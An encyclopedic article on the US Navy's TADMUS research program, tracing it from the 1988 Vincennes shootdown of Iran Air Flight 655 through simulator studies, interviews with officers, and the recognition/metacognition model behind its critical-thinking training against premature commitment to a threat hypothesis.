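# The US Navy's TADMUS program and critical-thinking training against premature commitment to a threat hypothesis

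## The Vincennes shootdown and the Navy's research program

Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) was a US Navy research program of the 1990s. Its researchers studied how officers in a warship's control room decide, within minutes, whether an unknown aircraft is about to attack. They developed training and computer displays to improve those decisions, including a short course in critical thinking that taught officers to build an explanation of an aircraft's behavior and then look for what was wrong with it. The course was meant to counter premature commitment, in which an officer settles on one explanation and discounts later evidence against it while there is still time to test it.

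The program grew out of a disaster on 3 July 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The fullest record is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his team compared the crew's testimony with the second-by-second data from the ship's computers.

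### Roles, terms and rules

The crew of a modern warship fights from the combat information center (CIC), where sensor data come together and the captain decides whether to fire. The tactical action officer (TAO) runs the fight on the captain's behalf, and specialists at consoles supply both with information. On Vincennes, Captain Will Rogers had split the work for duty in the Persian Gulf. The TAO handled surface targets, while another experienced officer, known by the radio call sign Golf Whiskey, advised the captain on air threats. Two petty officers were also important in the incident: the identification supervisor, whose job was to identify each aircraft, and the tactical information coordinator, who updated the rest of the team over the internal voice circuits.

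A track is a numbered contact, such as an aircraft or a boat, that the ship's sensors are following. An operator "hooks" a track to display its altitude or speed on a small readout at the console. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio challenge that an aircraft's transponder should answer with a code. Military aircraft answer in Mode II, among others. Both civil and military aircraft can answer in Mode III, so a Mode III reply does little to distinguish them.

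Rules of engagement are the orders that define when a crew may fire. An earlier attack had strongly influenced the rules in force in July 1988. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. Stark's crew had followed the jet on radar, but they did not treat it as an attacker and fired nothing in defense. Commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules and a reminder that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Cox (2018) recounts in *The Fog of War* that the president widened their authority again after US and Iranian forces fought in April 1988, allowing them to engage Iranian warships caught attacking neutral merchant vessels.

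The Stark and the Vincennes made opposite errors. The Stark failed to fire on an aircraft that was attacking it, and the Vincennes shot down an airliner it mistook for an attacker. The first error contributed to the second, as Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the grounds for Rogers's decision to fire. A navy can prevent some attacks like the one on the Stark by telling captains to shoot sooner, but they will then shoot down more airliners. Crews have to interpret the evidence better to reduce both errors at once.

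### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

Vincennes was already in a gun battle when the airliner took off. Iranian small boats had fired on the ship's helicopter that morning, and at about 10:13 local time Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on two groups of boats approaching them. Intelligence had also led the crew to expect aircraft. On 25 June, Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. Commanders had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown during the April fighting. An Iranian P-3 patrol plane was also flying about 60 nautical miles to the west, where it could have passed targeting data to an attacker.

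The table shows the recorded data alongside events in the combat center, as the US Department of Defense inquiry reconstructed them. Distances are in nautical miles (nm) from Vincennes.

| Local time | Recorded data on the airliner | In the combat information center |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 nm, 900 feet, over the runway; Mode III, code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy", the standing label for flights out of Iran. The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule, which has Flight 655 leaving 27 minutes earlier. |
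| 10:18 | 44 nm, 2,500 feet | The track's number changes from 4474 to 4131. |
| 10:19 | 40 nm, 4,000 feet | The crew sends its first warning, on the military distress frequency. |
| 10:20 | 34 nm, 6,160 feet; still only Mode III | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II reply, code 1100, and a "possible F-14". A colleague tags the track "F-14" on a large screen. The forward gun jams. |
| 10:21 | 29 nm, 7,000 feet | Golf Whiskey tells the task force commander that an F-14 is closing and that Vincennes will fire at 20 nm unless it turns away. The commander agrees but wants warnings first. An officer jumps up and calls out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge it. |
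| 10:22 | 20 nm, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds his fire. Some operators later remember the aircraft starting to descend. |
| 10:23 | 16 nm, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | The tactical information coordinator calls out updates at every gap on the voice circuit. Golf Whiskey hears repeated reports of falling altitude. |
| 10:24 | 12 nm, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles leave at 10:24:22 and strike 21 seconds later, at 8 nm and 13,500 feet. |

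The airliner climbed from takeoff until the missiles hit it. It never sent a Mode II code, and it stayed inside its assigned airway.

Fogarty's team traced the Mode II report to a probable cause. The supervisor read IFF replies on a separate indicator, which received replies from a set distance. That distance did not follow a hooked track automatically, so he had to adjust it by hand. He left it set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, and a military aircraft parked at the airfield could have sent the reply. After the report, the tactical information coordinator challenged the track again and got only Mode III, but he continued to treat it as an F-14.

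The reports that the aircraft was descending are harder to explain, because the coordinator's own readout would have shown its altitude rising, and so would Golf Whiskey's. Golf Whiskey passed the reports to Rogers as fact without looking at the console directly in front of him. Golf Whiskey later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet near the moment of firing, but the tapes show that figure as the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

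Rogers also thought it odd that the aircraft was flying 3 or 4 miles to one side of the airway's center, since the airliners he had watched kept to the middle. The airway was 20 miles wide, but the large screen in front of Golf Whiskey showed it as a single line.

### What went wrong: the official answer and its rivals

Because testimony and tapes disagreed so sharply, Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed. Drawing on their advice, the US Department of Defense inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data, which it called "scenario fulfillment", may have played a major role. According to the inquiry, once the coordinator had heard "Mode II" and "F-14", he unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit an attack he already expected. Scenario fulfillment is closely related to confirmation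 bias, the tendency to seek or accept evidence that supports what one already believes. Hutchins and Duffy (1992) drew that connection in *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* when they described the TADMUS program's aims.

The diagnosis is plausible and fits the unheeded Mode III reply well, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on a reading of a few people's states of mind after the event, and Fogarty offered a more ordinary explanation in the same document. The aircraft's range was falling, and the coordinator may have called out ranges that listeners took for altitudes, or confused the two figures on his readout. Either mistake could have happened without a prior belief that the aircraft was an F-14, although that belief would help explain why nobody caught it.

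Fogarty's superiors also disagreed about whether the errors mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought Golf Whiskey's last report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and sent him a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had the letter withdrawn. He reasoned that without the F-14 label the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", that an attacker might send any IFF code or none, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds from first hearing of the threat to decide whether to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the boats. If Crowe was right, clearer thinking about the same facts would still have led to the order to fire. Fogarty was less sure, and wrote that Rogers might not have engaged if he had relied only on the data in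 the ship's computers.

The evidence on whether an unidentified aircraft was likely to be military is mixed. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Those figures suggest that an F-14 was a sensible first guess, but crews challenge aircraft that already worry them. Commercial traffic was also heavy, with at least 1,775 flights passing through the air traffic center in Oman in a single week of July.

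#### The displays

The ship's Aegis system, which joined its radar to its weapons and computers, tracked the airliner accurately but presented the result badly. Four large screens gave the captain and his senior officers their main picture, and none could show an aircraft's altitude in real time. To learn whether the aircraft was climbing, an officer had to select it, read its altitude on a small display and compare the number with an earlier one. Rogers's own console was focused on the boats, and he routinely left the readouts to his operators. Crowe, who had watched a partial reconstruction on an Aegis mock-up, wanted altitude shown on the large screens and some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

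#### The reused track number

Flight 655's first track number was 4474. The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the computers in Vincennes switched to that number within about a minute. Three minutes later the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 on the shared data link for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator in Vincennes then selected 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an altitude of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots. Anyone who still thought of the airliner as 4474 could have mistaken the other plane's altitude and speed for the airliner's.

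Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no second aircraft carried the number 4131. That finding doesn't address the airliner's old number. The identification supervisor later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, which was about 65 knots faster than its actual speed and very close to the other aircraft's. The match could be chance, and it does not by itself explain the reported descent.

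#### The captain and the organization

Commander David Carlson, who commanded Sides, blamed the shootdown on Vincennes's aggressiveness. He wrote in a naval magazine in 1989 that other officers called the ship "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint was "not her long suit", as reported by the Los Angeles Times in *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, he considered the shootdown the climax of an aggressiveness he had first noticed four weeks earlier, and he thought track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

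Carlson's own ship provides a partial comparison. Two men in Sides thought the aircraft was the regular airliner, though their tactical action officer did not remember hearing them say so. Carlson himself dismissed it as a threat without needing to work out that it was an airliner, because its course would take it past Sides, it was sending out no radar signals, and F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. But nobody was shooting at Sides, and the aircraft was heading for Vincennes. Rogers's conduct in the last minutes is also mixed evidence for the charge. He had permission to fire at 20 miles and his adviser pressed him to do so, but he waited because the missing radar signals bothered him.

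Other critics looked beyond individuals for causes. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, examined organizational and contextual causes when most studies concentrated on stress. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, treated the case as a failure of control in large military systems. The inquiry contains evidence for that view. Rogers moved his best air-defense officer into the Golf Whiskey seat and left the post of antiair warfare coordinator to an officer who had not finished qualifying for it. That post should have provided a second check on air reports. In the last two minutes, the officer repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, while a colleague requested a guidance radar from the system more than twenty times. The tactical information coordinator thought this officer was weak and began to lead in his place.

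#### Why the cause matters

Each diagnosis calls for a different remedy. A larger altitude display would have shown that the aircraft was not descending, whatever the crew believed. A change to the data link would stop computers from reissuing a track number so soon. If the captain was too aggressive, the remedy lies with the people who choose captains and write their orders. Training in judgment would have helped only if someone in the room had contrary evidence available and failed to use it despite having time.

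That was true of the coordinator and of Golf Whiskey, so premature commitment is a fair description of what they did. It fits Rogers less well, because he acted on false reports from people he had reason to trust and had raised one doubt of his own. Training might have led him to ask for the altitude again. The causes also interacted, since a hidden altitude figure makes a fixed belief harder to correct. The shootdown therefore justifies research on judgment, but it does not show that better judgment alone would have saved the airliner.

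### The TADMUS program

Fogarty had recommended a study of stress in ships with highly sophisticated command systems, and Crowe had asked for better human engineering of the Aegis displays. TADMUS took up both subjects. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris write in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* that the Navy began the program because of both the Vincennes and Stark incidents.

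The Office of Naval Technology was the program's first sponsor and issued a program plan for fiscal year 1990. The Office of Naval Research later took over. Two Navy laboratories shared the work. The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego defined the decision task, built the measures and worked on displays, while the Naval Training Systems Center in Orlando studied the effects of stress and developed training. Both changed their names during the program. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith reviewed the program's first seven years while planning a last phase that would combine the training with the displays.

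Some people misunderstood the program's purpose because of its title. Riffenburgh (1991), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study*, explained that the program was meant to help people make decisions in situations that happen to be stressful, not to reduce the stress.

Several lines of training ran side by side:

- Team coordination training taught crew members to pass on information before anyone asked for it.
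- Cross-training had them learn one another's jobs.
- Team self-correction training gave crews a structure for reviewing their own performance after an exercise.
- Stress exposure training explained what stress does to performance, taught ways of coping and then had trainees practice under rising pressure.
- Critical-thinking training dealt with the reasoning of the individual officer, and drew on the recognition/metacognition model, a theory that experts first recognize a situation and then, if time and stakes allow, check and repair that recognition.

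The San Diego laboratory's main product was the decision support system, a set of prototype displays for the captain and the tactical action officer.

### The simulator and its yardstick

Most of the program's experiments used the same simulator, the Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams (DEFTT). The San Diego team didn't have time to build one from scratch, so it adapted a PC-based trainer for antisubmarine crews. Hutchins and Duffy describe six networked workstations, each representing a post in an Aegis cruiser: captain, tactical action officer, antiair warfare coordinator, tactical information coordinator, identification supervisor and electronic warfare supervisor. An experimenter at a seventh station ran the scenario and could alter it in response to what the team did. The simulation updated positions every six seconds and could hold 150 moving ships and aircraft. It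 recorded and time-stamped each operator's actions, and the voice circuits could carry background noise. Staff played the people a real crew would talk to, such as foreign pilots and the battle group commander.

DEFTT reproduced a combat center's posts, data and conversations, but not the risk of death or the conditions aboard Vincennes, where books and loose equipment fell off the consoles during a hard turn at 30 knots.

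The first scenario was a series of nine short episodes in the Middle East, each involving uncertainty about who was approaching and why. In the first episode, the team's cruiser is escorting another Navy ship in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft emerges from behind the mountains of Iran at 8,000 feet, flying erratically. It ignores challenges. Then the team picks up a distress call from a pilot who claims to be an Iraqi escaping from internment in Iran. At 32 miles, the aircraft has descended to 5,000 feet and is heading for the escorted ship at 400 knots, and the team has its last chance to react. It could fail to stop an attack, as the Stark did, or shoot down an aircraft that posed no threat, as the Vincennes did.

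Such episodes were hard to score because they have no answer key. Riffenburgh proposed that experienced officers first go through the scenario, stop at each decision point and agree on a value for every possible reading of the situation. In his example, three readings are worth 10, 2 and minus 20. A team's effectiveness was the total value of its choices as a percentage of the highest total available, so a team that picked the second reading would score 20 percent at that point, and one that picked the third would score minus 200 percent.

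Riffenburgh cautioned that the panel would establish what trained, experienced officers typically do, which is not necessarily what is right. Later experiments in the program also used experienced officers as subject matter experts and scored participants against their judgment. This method can show whether training brings participants closer to the experts, but it cannot detect an error that the experts share. In the summer of 1988, one such error might well have been a readiness to mistake an aircraft over Bandar Abbas for an F-14.

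## Interviews and simulator sessions: how officers judged unknown aircraft

The TADMUS researchers had to find out how officers judged unknown aircraft before they could improve those judgments. Interviewers asked experienced people to reconstruct their own encounters at sea, and the San Diego laboratory watched officers handle invented encounters in the DEFTT simulator. In the encounters described in interviews, officers usually recognized what they were facing and knew what to do. In the simulator, however, experienced officers failed to take about half of the actions their orders required.

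Both groups faced the problem that most facts about an aircraft fit more than one explanation. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, estimated that an officer with complete data would use about twelve variables, including altitude, speed, course, country of origin and radar emissions, to work out a contact's identity and intent. Two or three of these are rarely enough. Officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between, as Iran Air Flight 655 did when Vincennes fired. An aircraft that slows down at low altitude may be improving its aim, or it may have a harmless reason.

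### Fourteen incidents from the fleet

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf interviewed 31 experienced members of Aegis crews for *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (1993). They used the critical decision method, a semi-structured interview in which a person describes a difficult incident and then answers questions about what they noticed and considered at each decision. The crew members described 14 real incidents containing 183 decisions, of which 103 were assessments of the situation and 80 were choices about what to do.

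The analysts then coded how people had reached each assessment and found two strategies. In feature matching, an officer recognizes a situation as a type he already knows. For example, an aircraft that appears suddenly at low altitude and high speed, heading for the ship from an unfriendly country, immediately looks like an attacker. Story building is slower. When the facts fit no known type or seem to contradict one another, the officer links them into a causal account of what the aircraft is doing and why.

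Feature matching accounted for 87% of assessment activity and story building for 12%, according to Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. When choosing what to do, officers followed recognized tactics based on their rules of engagement 94% of the time. In the other 6%, they worked out a more general approach from past experience. In other reports of the same interviews, Hutchins and colleagues put story building at 13%, and Kaempf and colleagues put recognition at 95% of actions. Kaempf and colleagues also define the remaining 5% differently, as decisions in which someone compared several options.

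Hutchins and colleagues report that officers intended only 20 of the 80 actions to be the final response to an incident. They took another 24 to improve their tactical position, 22 to manage resources and 14 to get more information. Officers in these incidents therefore usually made a series of smaller moves rather than a single choice between firing and holding fire, and many of those moves left them time to change their minds.

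These results fit the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model. In this model, recognizing a situation brings to mind plausible goals, cues to watch, expectations about what will happen next, and a response that has worked before. In an easy case, the person carries out that response. In a harder one, he imagines carrying it out, looks for problems, and then modifies it or moves on to the next most typical response. Klein had already found that experienced decision makers in other fields made up to 90% of their decisions without considering alternatives.

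#### Training for the rare case

The program later developed a critical-thinking course that taught officers to build and test stories, which they had done in only about one assessment in eight. An obvious objection is that if officers nearly always work by recognition, it might be better to teach them more patterns to recognize.

The objection is weaker than it looks, partly because the analysts counted assessments rather than incidents. Story building made up 12 or 13% of the 103 assessments, or about 13, and the assessments came from 14 incidents. That averages nearly one per incident, although a few incidents may have contained most of them. Story building was therefore rare among the decisions in these interviews, but the need for it may have come up in many of the incidents.

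Feature matching can also produce a wrong assessment, as it did when the crew of the Vincennes took an airliner for an F-14. An assessment could be coded as feature matching whether or not it was correct. The 87% coded this way could therefore include some cases of premature commitment, in which an officer recognized the wrong pattern and kept to it. Training that helps officers notice a poor match would be useful in those cases too. It would have to teach them when to check as well as how, since an officer who questioned every match would run out of time.

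The designers of the program's displays drew a different lesson from the same interviews. Because officers relied so heavily on recognition, the designers wanted displays that made patterns easier to see, with some support for building stories as well. The percentages are compatible with both approaches, since they measure how often officers used each strategy, not how often each one failed or how serious the consequences were.

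#### What the interviews cannot establish

The interviews depended on memory, and an interview alone can't show whether a memory is accurate. Several of the Vincennes crew sincerely remembered an altitude that the ship's tapes contradicted. An officer who knows how an encounter ended may also remember his reasoning as more orderly than it was. Recognition is especially hard to recall because it is quick and often not deliberate, so the analysts had to infer some of it from what officers told them.

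The researchers' aims shaped the evidence too. Klein (2008) explains in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that the first researchers in this tradition wanted to learn how people made tough decisions with little time, high stakes and uncertain information, rather than how they fell short. That approach is sensible for discovering skills but poor for measuring how often they fail. The 14 incidents were also difficult cases rather than a random sample of watches at sea, so they cannot be used to estimate how often officers commit prematurely.

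### What experience changed

In *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) re-examined interviews that Kaempf, Klein and others had conducted with active-duty officers. They concentrated on nine incidents, in the Persian Gulf, the Gulf of Sidra and elsewhere, in which an officer had to decide whether to engage a contact of unknown intent without a declared war. Cohen and colleagues compared how more and less experienced officers had handled similar situations, and based much of their later course on the differences.

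Less experienced officers typically estimated the time they had left from the official range of the enemy's weapon, and once their ship was within it they stopped thinking and were ready to shoot. More experienced officers based their estimate on the particular enemy and situation, including the ranges at which that enemy had actually launched in training or combat and whether the night was too dark for the pilot to see their ship. They also asked what the aircraft would have to do before launching, such as change altitude or communicate, because those actions would give them warning. Meanwhile, they prepared their response and decided what would trigger it, so they could wait longer and still react quickly.

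Such waiting is risky because an enemy may not act as it has in the past. The officers of the Stark also did not expect an attack from the aircraft they were watching. The experienced officers' method is safer than simply waiting because they also prepare in case they are wrong.

Officers also differed in how they weighed the consequences of a mistake. Less experienced officers thought mainly about immediate goals, such as saving the ship and destroying hostile aircraft, while more experienced officers gave greater weight to longer-term consequences, including the risk of an international incident and of damage to their own careers.

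The difference most relevant to premature commitment was in how officers judged aircraft that fit no pattern. Junior officers noticed a fast aircraft heading for the ship as quickly as senior officers. They also knew the commercial flight schedules and the usual speeds and altitudes of patrols, and were good at spotting departures from these. But they were more likely to conclude that an aircraft was attacking when it did not look like a routine patrol and shared a few features with an attack. Senior officers were quicker to see that it didn't fit the attack pattern either. For example, it might be too far away to have located the ship, or be an odd choice of aircraft for that target.

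Less experienced officers often considered only an aircraft's speed, altitude, range and heading. More experienced officers also tried to consider the wider situation, such as why a country would want to attack, why it would choose this ship, and how the pilot could have found it. In several incidents, officers doubted that a contact was hostile because they had no intelligence about a planned attack.

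These differences are plausible, but Cohen and colleagues describe them as tendencies and give no counts. The officers were recalling different incidents, which may explain some of the differences. More experienced officers also tend to hold higher rank, so a captain may think about an international incident because his job requires it, rather than because of what he has learned about judging aircraft.

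It is even harder to show that the habits of experienced officers lead to better results. Using prior intelligence helped officers hold their fire in some of these incidents, but aboard Vincennes it favored firing, because intelligence reports had warned of an attack. Interviews can only suggest which habits are worth teaching. To find out whether a habit improves decisions, researchers would have to teach it to some officers and not others, then compare their performance.

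### Officers in the simulator

The San Diego laboratory ran two sets of sessions with simulated versions of the displays that ships already had. In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins and Kowalski (1993) described pilot sessions that the team used to work out its methods. Hutchins and colleagues then reported a baseline experiment meant to document how well experienced officers performed before they had any new aid.

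The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous. In the pilot sessions, initially friendly countries had reasons to change sides, and so many nations used Western equipment that an aircraft's type did not reveal whose it was. Scenarios often ended with the aircraft simply flying away, as many real encounters do. Without an answer key, the researchers looked for errors in how the teams had reached their decisions.

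| | Pilot sessions, Hutchins and Kowalski | Baseline experiment, Hutchins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Ten teams, each filling all six posts | Six pairs of captain and tactical action officer |
| Support posts | Filled by the team's own members | Filled by Navy personnel working with the researchers |
| Scenarios | Three per session, after a practice run | Four per pair, about 25 minutes each, with 11 to 14 contacts needing attention |
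| Source of the error count | Reports by an expert observer | Transcripts of everything the team said |
| Main result | 147 listed errors across all teams | Mean of 14 tactically significant errors, with a range of 9 to 22 |

The support posts were changed because some support teams in the pilot sessions passed information late or used the wrong procedures, which made experienced captains perform worse. Hutchins and Kowalski could not separate a captain's judgment from the quality of the help he was getting. They also saw teams improve from one scenario to the next as they learned to use the consoles, and planned more training for later participants.

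#### Errors in the pilot sessions

The observers' most common complaint, with 33 entries, was that a team had lost the tactical picture. Eighteen of these came from one scenario, so the total may reflect that scenario as much as any general weakness. Another 21 entries were for messages passed within the team that nobody acted on, and 15 were for being slow to detect or respond to an important contact. Teams also confused track numbers. In one scenario, people repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's number instead of a hostile one's, both when passing information and when ordering action.

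None of the 14 categories covered holding on to a mistaken assessment. The closest were failure to verify a reported track, with six entries, and failure to acknowledge or act on an intelligence message, with three. An officer could make either mistake because he had already made up his mind or because he was busy.

The teams seldom acted to test an aircraft's intent. A ship can do this by changing course. If the aircraft turns to keep heading for the ship, that is evidence of interest in it, and if the aircraft stays on its original course, the approach may have been a coincidence. Only one pilot team tried this. A few teams illuminated an aircraft with fire-control radar, which can prompt a pilot to reveal what he intends, but most of them did so as a step toward firing. Most teams also didn't use other options, such as launching decoys or firing a flare. Hutchins and Kowalski thought such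 actions could have been very effective, but felt unable to mark a team down for omitting them.

#### Errors in the baseline experiment

The baseline experiment used a stricter definition, under which an error was tactically significant if it could lead to loss of life or serious political embarrassment. Analysts searched the transcripts for three kinds of error: losing awareness of the situation, failing to defend the ship against a contact within weapon range, and violating the rules of engagement. Error counts from three Navy experts ranked the performances in nearly the same order (Kendall's W of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the experts did not necessarily agree on each individual error.

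Most of the errors were failures to act. Officers did not issue required warnings, did not respond to changes in an aircraft's movements or IFF replies, or took no defensive action when an aircraft came close enough to launch a weapon. In one case, the team had done nothing about two contacts that had passed the limit set in the rules of engagement.

Errors of lost awareness were more mixed, with 55% involving a wrong action and 45% a missing one. Wrong warnings made up 29% of these errors, and many went to aircraft still inside their own country's airspace. Only two cases (3%) involved wrongly engaging an aircraft, both with Mirage F-1 fighters. The analysts counted them as errors because the officers had skipped a required step before firing. In one, they had not established the aircraft's identity, and in the other they had neither warned it nor illuminated it with radar. The analysts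 did not conclude that firing was necessarily wrong, so neither case is a clear repeat of the Vincennes error.

Hutchins and colleagues attributed most of the failures to limits of memory and attention. The Aegis displays showed no altitude history, so an officer following several aircraft had to remember each one's earlier altitude. He also had to remember which aircraft he had warned and how each had responded. An officer could forget these details without having any fixed belief about the aircraft. If memory is the main problem, a display that shows the aircraft's history is a more direct remedy than a course in reasoning.

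#### Signs of premature commitment

Morrison and colleagues give the clearest report of premature commitment in their summary of errors from the baseline tests. Besides memory lapses, they describe officers who kept their initial threat assessment for a whole scenario regardless of new information. Other officers judged an aircraft by something that had nothing to do with it, such as old intelligence, a similar aircraft or the outcome of an unrelated event.

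Morrison and colleagues called the first of these a framing error and gave the second as an example of confirmation bias. Psychologists more often use "framing" for a change in people's choices when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. The first error, keeping an early assessment despite contrary evidence, is closer to what they usually call confirmation bias. It is also very close to premature commitment, and experienced officers made it in a setting where researchers could record what they did.

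But Morrison and colleagues do not say how often this happened. To count such cases, a researcher would need to know what the officer believed at each point, what contrary evidence had reached him, and whether he still had time to consider it. Even a complete transcript may not be enough, because an officer can consider and reject contrary evidence without saying so. In an ambiguous scenario, he may be right to reject it.

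The sessions had no comparison group either. Morrison and colleagues report that time pressure and ambiguous information increased decision biases, but every scenario in the baseline experiment was demanding, so its results alone cannot show how much each factor contributed. Its error rates also cannot be taken as typical of ships at sea, because the researchers put more difficult contacts in each scenario than officers would meet on most watches.

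### The order of the evidence

A controlled experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving officers the same evidence in different orders. If only the facts matter, the order should not change the final judgment. *Information Order and Outcome Framing* (Perrin, Barnett, Walrath and colleagues, 2001) studied whether the order of information and the framing of outcomes affect Navy officers' judgments.

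If judgments change with the order in such an experiment, that is stronger evidence of a weakness than the baseline sessions provide, but bias is not the only possible explanation. Order can carry real information about an aircraft. For example, an aircraft that turns away after a warning has behaved differently from one that turned away before it. An experienced officer may have learned to recognize such sequences and so have good reason to judge them differently.

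The order of reports can also distort officers' judgment in ways other than premature commitment. Officers who give too much weight to the first report commit too early, but others may give too much weight to the latest report and abandon a sound assessment because of one misleading fact. Training that only encouraged officers to doubt their first impression could help the first group and make the second group's judgments worse.

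## The recognition/metacognition model

The recognition/metacognition model is a theory of how experienced people decide what to doubt and when. Officers need some way to do this because doubting every first impression is no remedy. *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Wolf, 1996) illustrated the model with naval decisions, and the model became the basis of the program's critical-thinking course. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. In the model, it means checking and repairing a judgment after recognition has supplied it.

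People make similar checks in other skilled work. Good readers look for gaps and contradictions in their understanding of a text and return to earlier passages to fix them. Physicists verify a solution by checking, for example, that all the forces balance. Freeman and Cohen interviewed 33 Army majors and lieutenant colonels about planning for battle and reported a comparable mix of recognition and checking in *Training Metacognitive Skills for Situation Assessment* (1994).

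### How the model works

The process starts with recognition, when a few cues bring an interpretation to mind, such as "this aircraft is attacking". The officer organizes this interpretation, and the other knowledge it brings to mind, into a situation model, a picture of what is happening. When he judges intent, the model is usually a story that runs from the other side's motives to what the pilot will do next.

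To check the picture, the officer has to know which parts of it he observed and which he inferred. If he saw the aircraft turn toward his ship and concluded that it meant to attack, he observed only the turn. If he expects the aircraft to descend, the descent is also an inference until someone reads it off a display. A crew can easily lose track of the difference. Aboard Vincennes, "F-14" was an inference from a single IFF reply, but once an operator had put the label on a large screen, anyone who had missed the reply could mistake the identification for fact.

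The officer then critiques the links between his evidence and his conclusion. In their 1998 account of the model, Cohen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of problem he might find:

- An argument is incomplete if it does not settle the question that matters. An aircraft's speed and altitude may suggest that it is military without showing whether it is hostile.
- Two arguments conflict if one supports the conclusion and the other counts against it, as when an aircraft heads for the ship but flies slowly.
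- An argument is unreliable if it depends on an assumption that nobody has examined. A turn toward the ship suggests an attack only if the aircraft is close enough to have detected the ship.

He can correct these problems in three ways. The most direct is to collect more data. He can also shift his attention to another part of the situation, which may remind him of something he knows but had not thought of. Freeman and Cohen add that people can widen this search when they need to, and accept ideas only loosely related to the case. Finally, he can change an assumption, temporarily treating an uncertain belief as true or false to see what follows.

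Fixing one problem in a story often exposes another. Suppose an officer does not know how an aircraft found his ship, and assumes that a patrol plane passed on the position. This fills the gap in his story, but it may conflict with evidence that no patrol plane is flying. He then has to ask how reliable that evidence is. Cohen and colleagues think skilled people generally complete the story first, then look for conflicts, and then judge the assumptions it depends on.

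#### The quick test

All of this takes time, and a missile may arrive first. The quick test is the model's name for the rapid judgment whether to keep thinking or act now. It has three conditions:

1. There is still time before the officer has to commit himself.
2. A mistake would be costly.
3. The situation is unfamiliar, or there is some specific problem with the current assessment.

In Freeman and Cohen's description of the test, the officer acts on what he has already recognized if any one of the conditions fails. In 1998, Cohen and colleagues also described the test as weighing the consequences of delay, the consequences of error and how unusual the situation is. The two versions can lead to different decisions, because only in the second could very high stakes justify another look at a situation that seems routine. In both, the officer may apply the test consciously or almost automatically,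 and he repeats it as he goes along, so it also determines when he stops reconsidering.

The third condition is a weak point if the aim is to prevent premature commitment. An officer who has recognized the wrong pattern may find the situation familiar and so see no reason to check. The tactical information coordinator aboard Vincennes could have applied the quick test correctly and still proceeded without checking the assessment.

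### The slow aircraft from the direction of Iran

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the model with an incident from the interviews with naval officers. An aircraft was approaching an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran, low and on a straight course. It was emitting no radar signals and did not answer IFF challenges. Nearly everything about it suggested an attack, but it was flying slowly.

The antiair warfare coordinator thought of a harmless explanation almost at once. Friendly pilots sometimes switched off their transponders before flying near hostile territory and forgot to switch them back on afterward. But he went on to suppose that the aircraft was hostile and tried to explain why an attacker would fly so slowly.

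| Possible explanation | What the coordinator made of it |
|---|---|
| The pilot is searching for a target by eye. | He would be flying a search pattern, but his course is a straight line. |
| The pilot already knows from intelligence where the ship is. | He would be flying directly at the ship, and he is not. |
| The pilot is searching with radar. | The ship would detect the signals, and there are none. |
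| The pilot intends to fire blind and hope to hit something. | The Iranians had done it once, but it is unlikely. Nothing on hand can test it. |

The coordinator had tried hard to build a convincing story about an attack and failed, so he held his fire. He knew he could still be wrong, so he illuminated the aircraft with fire-control radar as a warning. The pilot immediately switched on his transponder and sent a friendly reply.

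In the model's terms, the slow speed was a conflict, and each explanation was an assumption that might resolve it. The coordinator checked three of the assumptions against data he already had and judged the fourth by its plausibility. The slow speed also gave him time, and a mistake in either direction could have killed people, so all three conditions of the quick test were probably met.

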